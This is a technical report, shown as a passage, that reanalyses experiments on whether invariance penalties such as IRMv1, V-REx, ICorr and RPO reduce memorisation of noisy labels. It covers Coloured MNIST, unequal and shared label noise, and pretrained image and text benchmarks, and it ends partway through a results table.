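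If colour follows the noisy label, the mislabelled training images closely resemble the test images, because colour contradicts the true class in 85% of the mislabelled images and 90% of the test images. A network that memorises nothing should then make almost as many errors on the mislabelled images as on the test images, and its memorisation score should be close to its test error. If colour follows the true label, colour misleads on only 15% of the mislabelled images, and such a network's score should be far below its test error.

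The next table compares these predictions with the reported scores at 25% noise. The predictions are this report's own calculations and assume that a network without memorisation errs only when colour contradicts the true class. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Test error | Predicted score, colour follows true label | Predicted score, colour follows noisy label | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
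| ERM | 60.5 | 10 | 57 | 74.5 |
| Mixup | 75.3 | 13 | 71 | 77.7 |
| GroupDRO | 51.7 | 9 | 49 | 54.5 |
| V-REx | 42.2 | 7 | 40 | 41.2 |
| IRMv1 | 26.8 | 4 | 25 | 26.8 |

The reported scores are much closer to the predictions for colour that follows the noisy label. The score is also within three points of the test error for every method except ERM. If colour followed the true label, each network would have had to memorise just enough wrong labels to bring its score close to its test error. The pattern is similar at lower noise rates, although ERM's score is again well above its test error. The experiment therefore probably used the original order, in which colour follows the noisy label.

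On that reading, most of the difference in scores reflects reliance on colour. Score and accuracy are then correlated largely by construction, because both depend on errors on images with a misleading colour, one on training images and the other on test images.

Some of the difference seems to come from memorisation. ERM's score is 17 points higher than its use of colour predicts, which suggests that it memorised about 40% of the wrong labels that its colour rule did not already fit. The same calculation gives about 23% for Mixup, 11% for GroupDRO and 2% each for V-REx and IRMv1 (own arithmetic). These estimates are rough, especially for IRMv1, whose results vary widely, but they support the claim that the two penalties discourage memorisation.

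These results give less support to the final premise, that less memorisation leads to better predictions. By this estimate, Mixup memorised less than ERM, but its test accuracy was 15 points lower. IRMv1 and V-REx both memorised little, and about the same amount, but their average accuracies differed by 15 points. At 25% noise, a network's reliance on colour seems to depend on more than how much it memorises.

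### Noise rates at which memorisation could explain the result

The results at 5% and 10% noise are a better test, because shape is then a better predictor than colour, whichever label the colour follows. An ERM network with unlimited data would therefore use shape. But ERM's accuracy fell from 97.1% without noise to 77.8% at 10% noise, so something about training on a limited dataset must explain the drop. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization*, likewise argue that noisy labels strengthen spurious features in a network's deep layers.

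At 10% noise, memorisation also matches accuracy better. If colour follows the noisy label, the memorisation score exceeds the prediction from colour by about 11 points for ERM, 5 for Mixup, 4 for IRMv1, 2 for V-REx and 1 for GroupDRO (own arithmetic). ERM has the largest excess and the lowest accuracy, and Mixup has the second-largest excess and the second-lowest accuracy. The other three are more accurate, but their standard errors are too large to rank them.

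These results are the strongest support on Coloured MNIST for the idea that memorising less helps, but the benefit is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures. IRMv1 and V-REx beat ERM by 9 and 6 points at 10% noise, and by less than 2 points at 5%. GroupDRO does as well as V-REx at both rates, although it has no term that penalises memorisation. So a penalty on differences between environments may help in these short runs, but another way of using the environment labels works about as well.

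### Further methods

Qiao and Low tested four more methods on the same data, without reporting their memorisation scores.

| Method | What it adds to training | Accuracy at 10% noise | Accuracy at 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-IRM | IRM with a limit on the information in the features | 83.7 ± 4.4 | 71.3 ± 5.8 |
| Fishr | Penalty on differences between environments in the variance of the gradients | 82.0 ± 1.3 | 67.6 ± 9.4 |
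| Fish | Reward for gradients that point the same way in different environments | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 37.7 ± 1.3 |
| CORAL | Matching of the features' means and variances across environments | 77.3 ± 1.4 | 37.2 ± 0.7 |

IB-IRM and Fishr did nearly as well as IRMv1 at 25% noise, while Fish and CORAL did slightly worse than ERM. Using several environments is therefore not enough by itself to improve on ERM. Qiao and Low conclude that methods such as Fish may lack robustness to label noise.

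A simpler explanation is that some of these methods cannot detect that colour's relationship to the label changes between environments. About half of the digits are green in each training environment, so a feature that records only colour has the same mean and variance in both, and CORAL does not penalise it. Fish compares the direction of the gradients. If colour follows the noisy label, the gradients in both environments increase the network's confidence in colour until it reaches about 80%, so they agree for much of training. Fishr compares the variance of the gradients, which does differ. For a network that uses only colour and is 85% confident, the variance of the logit gradient is 0.09 in one environment and 0.16 in the other. For a network that uses only shape, the two variances are equal (own arithmetic).

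Arjovsky and colleagues noted that matching the features within each class across environments could also solve this task. In their dataset, the distribution of colour within a class differs between environments, but its overall distribution is the same. The success or failure of all these methods can therefore be explained by whether they detect the change in colour's reliability, without reference to memorisation.

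### Variation between runs and the choice of models

Three searches are a small sample for a result that varies as much as IRMv1's. At 25% noise, accuracies of 57%, 73% and 89% would give nearly the reported average and standard error (own arithmetic). IRMv1's lead over ERM is about 3.7 times the combined standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over V-REx is only about 1.7 times, and at 15% noise V-REx had the higher average.

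The hyperparameter search probably contributes to this variation. *Towards Principled Disentanglement for Domain Generalization* (Hanlin Zhang, Yi-Fan Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds on DomainBed. Its code picks a random penalty weight λ between 0.1 and 100,000 for IRMv1 and V-REx, and applies the full penalty from a random step between 1 and 10,000. If Qiao and Low's standard settings were the same, only about nine of the 20 configurations in a search would apply a λ above 100 before training ended at step 5,000 (own arithmetic). One search might include a good combination of λ and starting step that another misses. IRMv1 also seems more sensitive to these choices than V-REx, which has the same ranges in this code but varied much less at 25% noise.

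In the same code, the random search always sets Mixup's blending parameter to 0.1, so most blended images are almost identical to one of their two originals. Zhang and colleagues found that strong blending protects against memorising noisy labels. Mixup's poor result at 25% noise may therefore be weak evidence about how it performs with stronger blending.

Choosing networks by their accuracy on test data makes all methods look better than they would in practice, where such data is rarely available. This particularly helps the penalised methods, because the right λ and starting step are hard to guess. Using held-out data from the training environments instead could lead to the wrong choice. At 25% noise, if colour follows the noisy label, a colour network would score 85% on such data and a shape network 75%, so the selection would favour colour. If colour follows the true label, the shape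 network would win, by 75% to 67.5% (own arithmetic). The rule against early stopping makes ERM look worse than it would in practice, since stopping early is one of its few defences against memorisation.

The penalties' success also depends on how the dataset is built. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a version of coloured MNIST with two colours per class. One test used four environments with a fixed colour for each class, and another used two environments in which the colour proportions changed from 60:40 to 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM in any of these tests, while a network trained on grey images worked perfectly.

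*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* swapped the roles of the two features in some experiments, so that colour was invariant and the digit was spurious. IRMv1's failures were more visible in this version. If the penalty responded only to invariance, the swap should make little difference. IRMv1's success on the usual version may therefore depend partly on properties of colour and shape.

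### Experiments that would isolate the effect

The most direct improvement would be to run the experiment at the same noise rates with colour following the noisy label and again with colour following the true label. If IRMv1 and V-REx kept their large lead in the second case, the better predictive power of colour could not explain it. The penalties could still act on colour directly, because colour's reliability would still differ between the environments, though by less (70% against 65% with 25% noise).

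Using grey images would remove that possibility. Without colour, and with the same noise rate in both, the environments would differ only by chance, so any reduction in fitted wrong labels would have to come from the penalty's effect on memorisation. The 2019 experiment used grey images only with ERM. The missing comparison is IRMv1 and V-REx on grey images, in runs long enough for ERM to memorise the wrong labels.

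A second control would redraw the label errors, and the colours that depend on them, on every pass through the training data. The noise rate would stay at 25%, but no image would keep the same wrong label long enough for the network to memorise it. Memorisation would probably be the cause if ERM then stopped following colour, and could not be the cause if ERM still followed it.

The memorisation score also needs a baseline, because a network can output an image's wrong label without having memorised it. Researchers could set aside some mislabelled images from the same environments and measure how often the network outputs their wrong labels without having trained on them. They could then subtract this share from the score on the training images. A network that uses only colour would score the same on both sets, whichever label the colour follows, so its corrected score would be zero.

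Comparing two ways of estimating the IRMv1 penalty could show where any resistance to memorisation comes from. One squares the gradient from a single batch. When batches are small, this also penalises variation between individual images, as the analysis of the gradients showed. The other, described by Arjovsky and colleagues, avoids this extra penalty by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches. If networks memorised more with the two-batch estimate than with the squared one, some of the protection would come from sampling noise rather than from comparing environments.

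## Noise that is shared by all environments or unequal between them

The argument's second premise is that what a network memorises in one environment is of no use in another. This premise holds for the uniform noise that Qiao and Low use. They contrast this noise with group-dependent noise, which Wang and colleagues (2021) found to harm models trained with fairness methods. Annotators can also make the same mistake in every environment, or one team can be more careless than another. In both cases an invariance penalty can act against the correct rule.

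### Kinds of label noise

Let η(*x*, *y*, *e*) be the probability that an example with input *x* and true class *y* in environment *e* gets a wrong label.

- Uniform noise has the same η for every example.
- Class-dependent noise varies with *y*. Annotators might mislabel 40% of the high digits but only 10% of the low ones. In pairwise noise, they confuse each class with one particular other class.
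- Input-dependent noise varies with *x*. Smudged digits may attract more errors than clear ones.
- Environment-dependent noise varies with *e*, for example because a different team labelled each environment.

Real data can combine all four. In each case, the noise has a part that a network can learn as a rule and a part that it can only memorise. If annotators mislabel 40% of the high digits, a network can learn to be 60% confident about high digits, and this rule holds in any environment with the same annotators. But it can't predict which high digits are mislabelled, so it has to memorise those labels to fit them. The second premise therefore still holds under class-dependent and input-dependent noise, as long as η stays below one half for every kind of input. Above one half, the wrong label becomes the better prediction, and the correct labels become the exceptions.

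### When annotators everywhere make the same mistake

Suppose each of two environments contains 1,000 digits, of which 30 are 7s with a crossbar. In both environments, the annotators mistake 24 of these 30 for 2s, and so put them in class 0, but label all other digits correctly. The table compares three networks that treat the crossed 7s differently (own calculations).

| What the network does | Loss per environment | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
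|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the true class of every digit with 97.6% confidence | 0.113 | 0 | 0 |
| Is undecided about crossed 7s and certain about the rest | 0.021 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts crossed 7s in class 0 with 80% confidence and is certain about the rest | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties are all zero, so only the loss separates the three networks, and it is lowest for the one that has learned the annotators' mistake. No value of λ changes this order. The original IRM constraint doesn't help either, because a crossbar goes with the label "class 0" equally often in both environments, which makes it an invariant feature with respect to the training labels.

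Six crossed 7s in each environment have the correct label, and a network would now have to memorise them. A penalty that discourages memorisation would also discourage fitting these 7s, although they are the only evidence against the mistake. An evaluation might not reveal the problem, because if the same annotators label the test set, the third network will be marked correct on the 80% of crossed 7s that they mislabel.

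The penalties do have an effect if the two teams mislabel at different rates. Suppose one team mislabels 80% of the crossed 7s and the other 40%. Across both environments, 60% of these digits are labelled "class 0", so ERM gives them a 60% probability of class 0. At λ = 1,000, either penalty lowers this to just over 50% (own arithmetic). The network becomes undecided, which is better than a confident mistake, but it does not recover the true class because nothing in the data shows which team was right.

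### One careful team and one careless team

Now suppose the errors are random again, but affect 10% of labels in one environment and 30% in the other. A network has learned the shape rule perfectly and memorised nothing. It gives the true class a probability of 80%, which matches the average accuracy of the labels. The table shows how the penalties affect this network at λ = 100, using the coefficients derived earlier (own arithmetic).

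| | 10% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.362 | 0.639 |
| V-REx coefficient, all examples | −27 | +29 |
| IRMv1 gradient *G* | −0.139 | +0.139 |
| IRMv1 coefficient, wrong labels | −34 | +36 |

V-REx pushes the network away from the cleaner environment's labels, nine out of ten of which are correct, and pulls it towards the noisier environment's labels 29 times as strongly as ERM does. In the earlier examples, a lower loss in one environment was a sign that the network had memorised more labels there. Here the annotators cause the difference in loss, but V-REx responds in the same way because it uses only the two average losses.

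The difference between the losses is 0.2 times the logit size, so the network can shrink it towards zero by becoming less confident. In the averaged form of V-REx that Qiao and Low use, the best single level of confidence at λ = 100 is 53%, compared with 80% under ERM. Alternatively, the network can memorise 200 of the 300 wrong labels in the noisier environment. Its output then agrees with 90% of the labels in both environments, both losses are 0.362 and the penalty is zero. The total is 0.36 with this memorisation and 0.67 at 53% confidence without it (own arithmetic). The penalty still discourages the network from memorising the 100 wrong labels in the cleaner environment, but it rewards memorisation in the noisier one.

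IRMv1 also penalises the correct network. At λ = 100, the penalty is 1.92 in each environment, while the two losses total 1.00. To avoid the penalty, the network's confidence would have to be 90% in one environment and 70% in the other, which is impossible if it applies the same shape rule to both. The network is overconfident in the noisier environment, where IRMv1 pulls it 36 times as strongly as ERM does towards the wrong labels it has not memorised.

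IRMv1 allows one solution that V-REx rules out. If the images show which environment they come from, for instance through the grain of the paper, the network can be 90% confident in one environment and 70% in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is then zero, but V-REx still penalises the difference between the losses, which are 0.325 and 0.611. To equalise the losses while keeping 70% confidence in the noisier environment, the network would have to lower its confidence in the cleaner one from 90% to about 55% (own arithmetic). Making confidence depend on the environment also has a drawback, since a new environment may have a different grain and the network would have no basis for setting its confidence there.

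### The equal-noise assumption behind V-REx

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* states the condition under which equal losses are a sensible goal. Krueger and colleagues prove that a predictor must use the true causal rule for the label if its losses are equal across all environments that could result from intervening on the inputs without changing how the label depends on them. The proof assumes that the lowest achievable error is the same for every input, a property they call homoskedasticity. In a footnote, they distinguish this property from a case in which the noise at the same input differs between environments.

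Input-dependent noise can make the losses unequal even if identical annotators label every environment. Suppose annotators everywhere mislabel 40% of smudged digits and 5% of clear ones, and 10% of the digits are smudged in one environment and 50% in the other. The overall noise rates are then 8.5% and 22.5%. The ideal network is 60% confident about smudged digits and 95% confident about clear ones, which gives losses of 0.246 and 0.436. At λ = 100, V-REx gives these two losses coefficients of about −18 and +20. IRMv1 assigns no penalty, because the network's confidence is right for each kind of digit (own arithmetic). V-REx therefore needs the environments to have the same mix of inputs, as well as noise that depends on the input in the same way.

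Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does not distinguish a network that has learned too little from inherently noisy data, so it "can force the model to make equally bad predictions everywhere". They tested it on small regression problems by Arjovsky and colleagues, in which every variable is a linear function of others plus normally distributed noise. V-REx handled hidden common causes and inputs that mixed causes and effects of the target, but it performed poorly in the versions with unequal noise, where IRM succeeded.

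That success of IRM does not extend to wrong class labels. In a regression problem, the targets might scatter around the same line in both environments, with a variance of 1 in one and 4 in the other. The line is still the average target at every input, so a model that predicts it has an IRMv1 penalty of zero. Its losses, at half the squared error, are 0.5 and 2, and V-REx penalises the difference heavily. Switching class labels, however, moves the average. If the classes are labelled 0 and 1, the average label of an image in class 1 is 0.9 at 10% noise and 0.7 at 30% noise, so a correct classifier fails the tests of both methods (own arithmetic).

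V-REx can still perform well when noise is unequal. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, chance in the environment and in the agent's behaviour makes the noise uneven and shifts the inputs. Krueger and colleagues added misleading features to two simulated robot tasks, and V-REx beat both IRM and ERM on average over ten runs. The researchers infer that its robustness to shifts in the inputs outweighed the problem with noise in these tasks.

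### The two-bit model

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reduces Coloured MNIST to a much smaller model with two inputs, which allows an exact check of what strong penalties do. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) use this model in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* to study unequal noise in the inputs. The first input, $x_1$, stands for shape and is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label *y* equals $x_1$ in 90% of cases and is the opposite in the rest, so every environment has 10% label noise. The second input, $x_2$, stands for colour. It is set from the noisy label and disagrees with it with probability β, which is 0.20 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other.

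The predictor is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the loss is half the squared error. The best invariant predictor uses shape alone, with $w_1 = 0.8$ and $w_2 = 0$, and has a loss of 0.18 in every environment.

Even without input noise, a very strong IRMv1 penalty fails to find the invariant predictor. Exactly four pairs of weights make the IRMv1 gradient zero in both environments: the invariant predictor, the predictor that always outputs zero, and two that combine shape with colour. One of the last two, with weights of about 0.63 and 0.33, has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it. When colour reverses and β is 0.9, its loss rises to 0.38, compared with 0.30 for ERM. Adding more environments of this kind would not rule this predictor out, because its gradient is zero for every value of β (own calculation). V-REx does find the invariant predictor here.

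#### Adding unequal noise to the inputs

Jin and colleagues then add a small random number to both inputs of each example, leaving the labels unchanged. The number has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01 in one environment, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.02 in the other. They illustrate such noise with photographs of dogs that have snow on their coats in one set and water in another.

They report that IRMv1 and V-REx now converge to the zero predictor as λ goes to infinity, with a loss of 0.50 in every environment. The loss of their own method, ICorr (invariant correlation), stays at 0.1805, almost equal to that of the best invariant predictor. But the equations in their appendix also have nonzero solutions. The last column of the table gives the loss of the solution with the lowest training loss (own calculation). All losses are for noise-free inputs with β = 0.9.

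| Method | No input noise | Unequal input noise, as reported | Unequal input noise, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| V-REx | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| ICorr | 0.18 | 0.1805 | 0.1805 |

For V-REx, weights of about 0.71 and 0.19 give a loss of 0.173 in both training environments. The variance penalty is therefore zero, as it is for the zero predictor, but the loss is far lower, so these weights should give a lower V-REx objective however large λ is. For IRMv1, the corresponding weights are about 0.42 and 0.46. In simulations by Jin and colleagues, IRMv1 relied increasingly on colour as λ grew, then jumped to zero at a λ of about 2²⁵. With a penalty that large, rounding errors can exceed the ordinary loss, which may explain the jump.

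Their main point still holds after the correction. Slightly unequal input noise is enough to keep both penalties from selecting the invariant predictor, and IRMv1 performs worse than a predictor that ignores its inputs. V-REx's performance drops less than they report, and it still beats ERM when the colours reverse.

#### Why ICorr is unaffected

ICorr replaces the variance of the losses with the variance of another number:

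$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}\big(\{\rho_e : e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}\}\big), \qquad \rho_e = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(f(x) - \mathbb{E}_e[f(x)])\,y\big]$$

Jin and colleagues call $\rho_e$ the correlation between output and label, but it is a covariance, since they do not divide by the standard deviations. Noise that is independent of the label adds nothing to $\rho_e$ on average. In the two-bit model, $\rho_e = 0.8w_1 + (1-2\beta_e)w_2$, which is equal in both environments only if $w_2 = 0$. The penalty removes colour, and the ordinary loss then sets $w_1$ to about 0.77.

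Their Theorem 3.1 extends this to a regression model with many inputs. If the invariant features can be recovered from the inputs, the desired predictor has the same $\rho_e$ in every environment, whatever the input noise. Equal covariances are therefore necessary for that predictor, but the theorem does not show they are sufficient. Two corollaries show that the same predictor can have a nonzero IRMv1 gradient and unequal losses.

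The theorem covers noise in the target only if the noise has the same distribution in every environment. Unequal rates of switched labels would make ICorr fail too. When classes +1 and −1 are equally common, switching a share η of the labels multiplies $\rho_e$ by 1 − 2η. At noise rates of 10% and 30%, the covariance of a perfect shape rule shrinks to 80% of its clean value in one environment and 40% in the other, and ICorr penalises the rule for the difference (own derivation).

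### Larger tests of ICorr

The larger experiments also vary the noise in the images. Jin and colleagues trained small networks on Coloured MNIST with 25% label noise in every environment, 100 times for each setting. They added random pixel noise to the images of one training environment and left the other's clean. The table gives average test accuracy (%) on clean images. The test labels are also 25% noisy, so a rule based on shape can again score at most 75%.

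| Method | No pixel noise | Pixel noise of variance 0.5 | Pixel noise of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.1 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| IRMv1 | 67.5 | 36.9 | 31.2 |
| V-REx | 69.0 | 43.2 | 33.0 |
| Fishr | 69.1 | 37.0 | 27.0 |
| ICorr | 68.3 | 53.7 | 44.2 |

Pixel noise in one environment removed nearly all the benefit of IRMv1 and Fishr, and at the higher level of pixel noise V-REx also did slightly worse than ERM. Label noise was the same throughout, so the drop comes from the images. ICorr was less affected, but its average at the higher level was below chance, and its individual runs ranged from 18% to 68%. The theory explains only part of these results.

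In the tests on the real images of PACS and VLCS, each environment had a different amount of added pixel noise. Averaged over the four test environments, ICorr reached 89.5% on PACS and 80.4% on VLCS, compared with 87.0% and 78.0% for ERM (averages calculated for this report). IRMv1 was slightly behind ERM on PACS and slightly ahead on VLCS. The published table has no error margins, and the networks were chosen using data from the test environment.

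ICorr also beat ERM by about one percentage point on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. These figures are averages over all test images, so they do not show whether the minority groups benefited. The noise differed between the two classes during training but not during testing. A network could therefore have used the graininess of a training photograph to predict its class, which makes the noise itself a spurious feature.

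None of these experiments varied the label noise between environments. They are evidence that IRMv1 and V-REx are fragile when environments differ in image quality. They don't test whether the penalties stop models from memorising wrong labels, and they give no reason to expect ICorr to do so.

### Adjusting the penalty to the quality of the data

If unequal noise misleads a penalty that treats all environments alike, the penalty could take the noise into account. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Regularization Penalty Optimization for Addressing Data Quality Variance in OoD Algorithms*, do this with an objective called LipIRM. It gives every environment its own IRMv1 penalty weight $\lambda_e$ and adds a term for individual regions of the input:

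$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R_e(f) + \lambda_e \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0} R_e(w \cdot f)\big\|^2 \Big] + \kappa \int \rho(x)\,[f'(x)]^2\,dx$$

The last term is a Lipschitz penalty, which grows when the output changes steeply with the input. The coefficient κ sets its overall strength, and ρ(*x*) sets its strength near the input *x*. This ρ is unrelated to ICorr's $\rho_e$. A model that memorises one wrong label among correctly labelled neighbours must change its output sharply around that point, so the term penalises memorisation whether or not it differs between environments.

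For regression with a single input, small noise and squared error, Yu and colleagues derive the weights that bring the fitted function closest to the true one on average. They divide the data into groups of similar examples. For group *k*, let $v_k$ be the standard deviation of the noise in the targets and $r_k$ the density of the data. For an environment with $N_e$ examples, the best weights are proportional to

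$$\rho_k \propto \left(\frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)^{4/5}, \qquad \lambda_e \propto \frac{N_e}{\sum_{k \in e} (v_k/r_k)^{4/5}}$$

Noisy or sparse groups get more smoothing, and environments with many such groups get a smaller IRMv1 penalty. The adjustment is modest. For classes coded 0 and 1, noise of 10% and 30% gives standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.46. If the environments are otherwise alike, the noisier one gets 1.4 times as much smoothing and 71% of the penalty weight. In the example of the careful and careless teams, this lowers the IRMv1 penalty on the correct network from 3.8 to about 3.3 if the cleaner environment keeps λ = 100 (own arithmetic). The correct rule is still penalised, so any protection against wrong labels must come mostly from the smoothing. The formulas do not cover classification, and Yu and colleagues offer them there only as a reasonable guess.

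Density matters more than noise in these formulas. A group with a tenth of another group's density gets 6.3 times as much smoothing (own calculation). This could be harmful if the sparse group consists of minority examples, such as digits in the unusual colour, because those examples are the best evidence against a spurious rule.

In practice, nobody knows a group's noise level in advance. The algorithm, regularization penalty optimization (RPO), first trains a model with all weights equal. It uses that model's average error on each group as an estimate of the noise, computes new weights and trains again from scratch. Like V-REx, this method does not distinguish noisy groups from groups that are hard to learn, so the estimate can be too high. It can also be too low, because if the first model memorises a group's wrong labels, its error there is close to zero and the group looks clean. Crossed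 7s that annotators everywhere mistake for 2s would also look cleaner than they are, since the model would learn to label them as 2s.

Yu and colleagues tested RPO on Coloured MNIST, treating each digit in each environment as a group. They made a few of these groups smaller and switched 30% of their labels. Corrupting three of the thirty groups sharply reduced the accuracy of existing domain generalisation methods. The table shows the contribution of each part of RPO to accuracy, in per cent, when the corrupted groups were concentrated in one environment and when the same digits were corrupted across environments.

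| Version | Bad data in one environment | Bad data in the same digits |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted smoothing only | 39.8 | 67.9 |
| Adjusted IRMv1 weights only | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| Both (RPO) | 64.3 | 69.9 |

Adjusting the environment weights helped most when one environment had noisier labels than the others, and adjusting the smoothing helped most when the same kind of digit had noisy labels in several environments. This fits the distinction between unequal and shared noise. In both cases, the full method beat the better of its two parts by less than the variation between runs.

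In the settings shown, RPO had the best average results among about twenty methods, including one that combines IRM with an existing method for learning from noisy labels. But the corrupted groups were always small as well as noisy, so the gains could come from handling scarce data better. The experiments do not show how much of the gains would remain if the groups were equal in size and differed only in label noise.

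## Tests on real images and text with pretrained networks

The fifth premise is that a network which memorises fewer wrong labels predicts better in new environments. The Coloured MNIST results support it only partly, and they come from small networks trained from scratch. Qiao and Low made the same comparison on real photographs and text, using pretrained networks, which have already learned general features from a much larger dataset. In these tests, IRMv1 and V-REx no longer outperformed ordinary training (ERM).

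### How the tests were set up

For images, Qiao and Low used ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. For text, they used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They added 10% or 25% label noise and trained for 5,000 steps. As before, they ran three hyperparameter searches for each method, with 20 random settings per search.

Three of the datasets contain a known spurious feature: the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and whether a comment mentions Black people in CivilComments. Each dataset has four groups, such as water birds on land. In one version, Qiao and Low treated the four groups as four environments, which requires group labels that are rarely available in practice.

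They also built a more realistic version with two environments and marked it with a plus sign. In Waterbirds+, each environment gets half of the birds on their usual background, or roughly 2,280 images. The first environment also gets a third of the birds on the unusual background, about 80 images, and the second gets two thirds, about 160 (all three counts are own arithmetic). CelebA+ divides its 1,387 blond men in the same way. For all these datasets, they used early stopping and selected the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

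The other four datasets have no labelled spurious feature. PACS contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four photo collections. OfficeHome contains images of everyday objects in four styles, and TerraIncognita contains animal pictures from camera traps at four locations. Qiao and Low trained on three environments and tested on the fourth, rotating through all four. They chose networks using 20% of the test data and did not stop training early.

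### Results with a known spurious feature

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over the three searches.

| Method | Waterbirds+, no noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | CelebA+, no noise | 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 ± 0.4 | 64.6 ± 0.5 | 50.4 ± 0.9 | 71.7 ± 2.9 | 65.4 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 1.7 |
| Mixup | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 61.8 ± 2.0 | 51.3 ± 1.5 | 71.1 ± 1.2 | 64.6 ± 1.8 | 52.6 ± 1.7 |
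| GroupDRO | 82.6 ± 0.4 | 65.6 ± 0.8 | 51.2 ± 0.7 | 71.9 ± 2.0 | 61.7 ± 1.7 | 57.0 ± 1.7 |
| V-REx | 78.3 ± 0.3 | 66.6 ± 0.9 | 51.9 ± 0.5 | 73.9 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 2.0 | 50.0 ± 0.7 |
| IRMv1 | 78.5 ± 0.8 | 63.3 ± 0.5 | 47.8 ± 1.8 | 75.4 ± 4.3 | 62.4 ± 2.5 | 53.0 ± 1.2 |

V-REx had the best result on both datasets at 10% noise. It led ERM by 2.0 points on Waterbirds+ and 4.5 points on CelebA+, both less than twice the combined standard error. At 25% noise on CelebA+, it was 5 points behind ERM, or 2.7 times the combined standard error (own arithmetic). IRMv1 was behind ERM in all four comparisons with noise.

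With the four groups as environments, neither penalty helped at 10% noise. On Waterbirds, ERM reached 61.4%, V-REx 59.2% and IRMv1 58.8%. On CelebA, ERM reached 63.1% and V-REx 60.2%. The figures for the other three methods are uncertain because the paper's main table and appendix assign the same three pairs of results (without noise and at 10% noise) to different methods. At 10% noise, IRMv1 has 59.3% in the main table and 61.7% in the appendix, GroupDRO has 63.0% and 59.3%, and Mixup has 61.7% and 63.0%. None of the three beats ERM in either version.

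ERM benefits from balanced sampling in this version. The DomainBed framework draws equally many images from every environment, so all four groups appear equally often in training. The background then matches the type of bird only half of the time, leaving no spurious correlation for a penalty to remove. However, balancing also repeats the few minority images many times, which should make their wrong labels easy to memorise. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images. At 16 images per group and step, the network would train on each of them about 1,400 times in 5,000 steps (own arithmetic).

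The text results are similar, except that V-REx did slightly better. Qiao and Low left out Mixup because it cannot blend words. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | CivilComments, 10% noise | 25% noise | CivilComments+, 10% noise | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.9 ± 0.4 | 55.4 ± 0.1 | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| GroupDRO | 69.7 ± 0.3 | 55.4 ± 0.1 | 60.2 ± 0.9 | 52.2 ± 0.5 |
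| V-REx | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 56.0 ± 0.3 | 58.7 ± 1.7 | 54.9 ± 0.3 |
| IRMv1 | 66.9 ± 0.4 | 54.2 ± 0.3 | 54.8 ± 4.0 | 50.3 ± 1.8 |

V-REx beat ERM in three of the four comparisons, by at most 2.4 points. IRMv1 was behind ERM in all of them.

### Accuracy close to chance

Accuracy in these tests fell surprisingly far. On CelebA, ERM's average accuracy over all test images dropped from 93.5% without noise to 67.2% at 10% noise and 52.3% at 25%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. A pretrained network with more than 160,000 training images should be much more accurate than this with 10% wrong labels. The five methods were also within one point of each other at each noise rate, which suggests a shared upper limit on their accuracy.

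Qiao and Low write that they added noise to the training environments, and they don't explain the drop. One possibility is that the test labels were noisy too, and that the noise was applied once for every environment. If a network has accuracy *a* on clean labels and each test label is switched with probability η in each of *k* rounds, its measured accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 + \left(a - \tfrac12\right)(1-2\eta)^k$$

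The table compares this formula's values with ERM's average accuracy, in per cent. The formula's values (own calculation) assume that the network is as accurate as it was without noise, with *k* set to the number of environments.

| Dataset | *k* | 10% noise, predicted | 10% noise, reported | 25% noise, predicted | 25% noise, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | 2 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 55.7 |
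| CelebA+ | 2 | 76.8 | 76.2 | 60.5 | 60.3 |
| Waterbirds | 4 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 52.6 | 50.3 |
| CelebA | 4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 52.7 | 52.3 |

The match is close for CelebA, which has the most data. Waterbirds falls a few points short, as it would if the noise had also slightly damaged the networks. The explanation is a guess, and it fits CivilComments less well, because the worst-group accuracy of 56% is above the formula's maximum of 53% for four environments. The released code could show whether the explanation is right.

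If the guess is right, the tests understate any difference between the methods. A difference of 10 points on clean labels would shrink to 6.4 points on Waterbirds+ at 10% noise and to 0.6 points on CelebA at 25% (own arithmetic). Even if the guess is wrong, results this close to chance show little about which method learned the better rule. The most informative figures are therefore those for Waterbirds+ and CelebA+ at 10% noise, where V-REx did best and IRMv1 did worse than ERM.

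### Results on new styles and locations

The four datasets without a labelled spurious feature do not have this problem. In PACS, several methods classified about 90% of the photos correctly after training with 25% noise, which would be impossible if a quarter of the test labels were wrong. The table gives the percentage accuracy averaged over the four test environments.

| Method | PACS, 10% / 25% noise | VLCS, 10% / 25% | OfficeHome, 10% / 25% | TerraIncognita, 10% / 25% |
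|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.0 / 74.5 | 75.0 / 71.9 | 62.2 / 54.9 | 52.1 / 48.5 |
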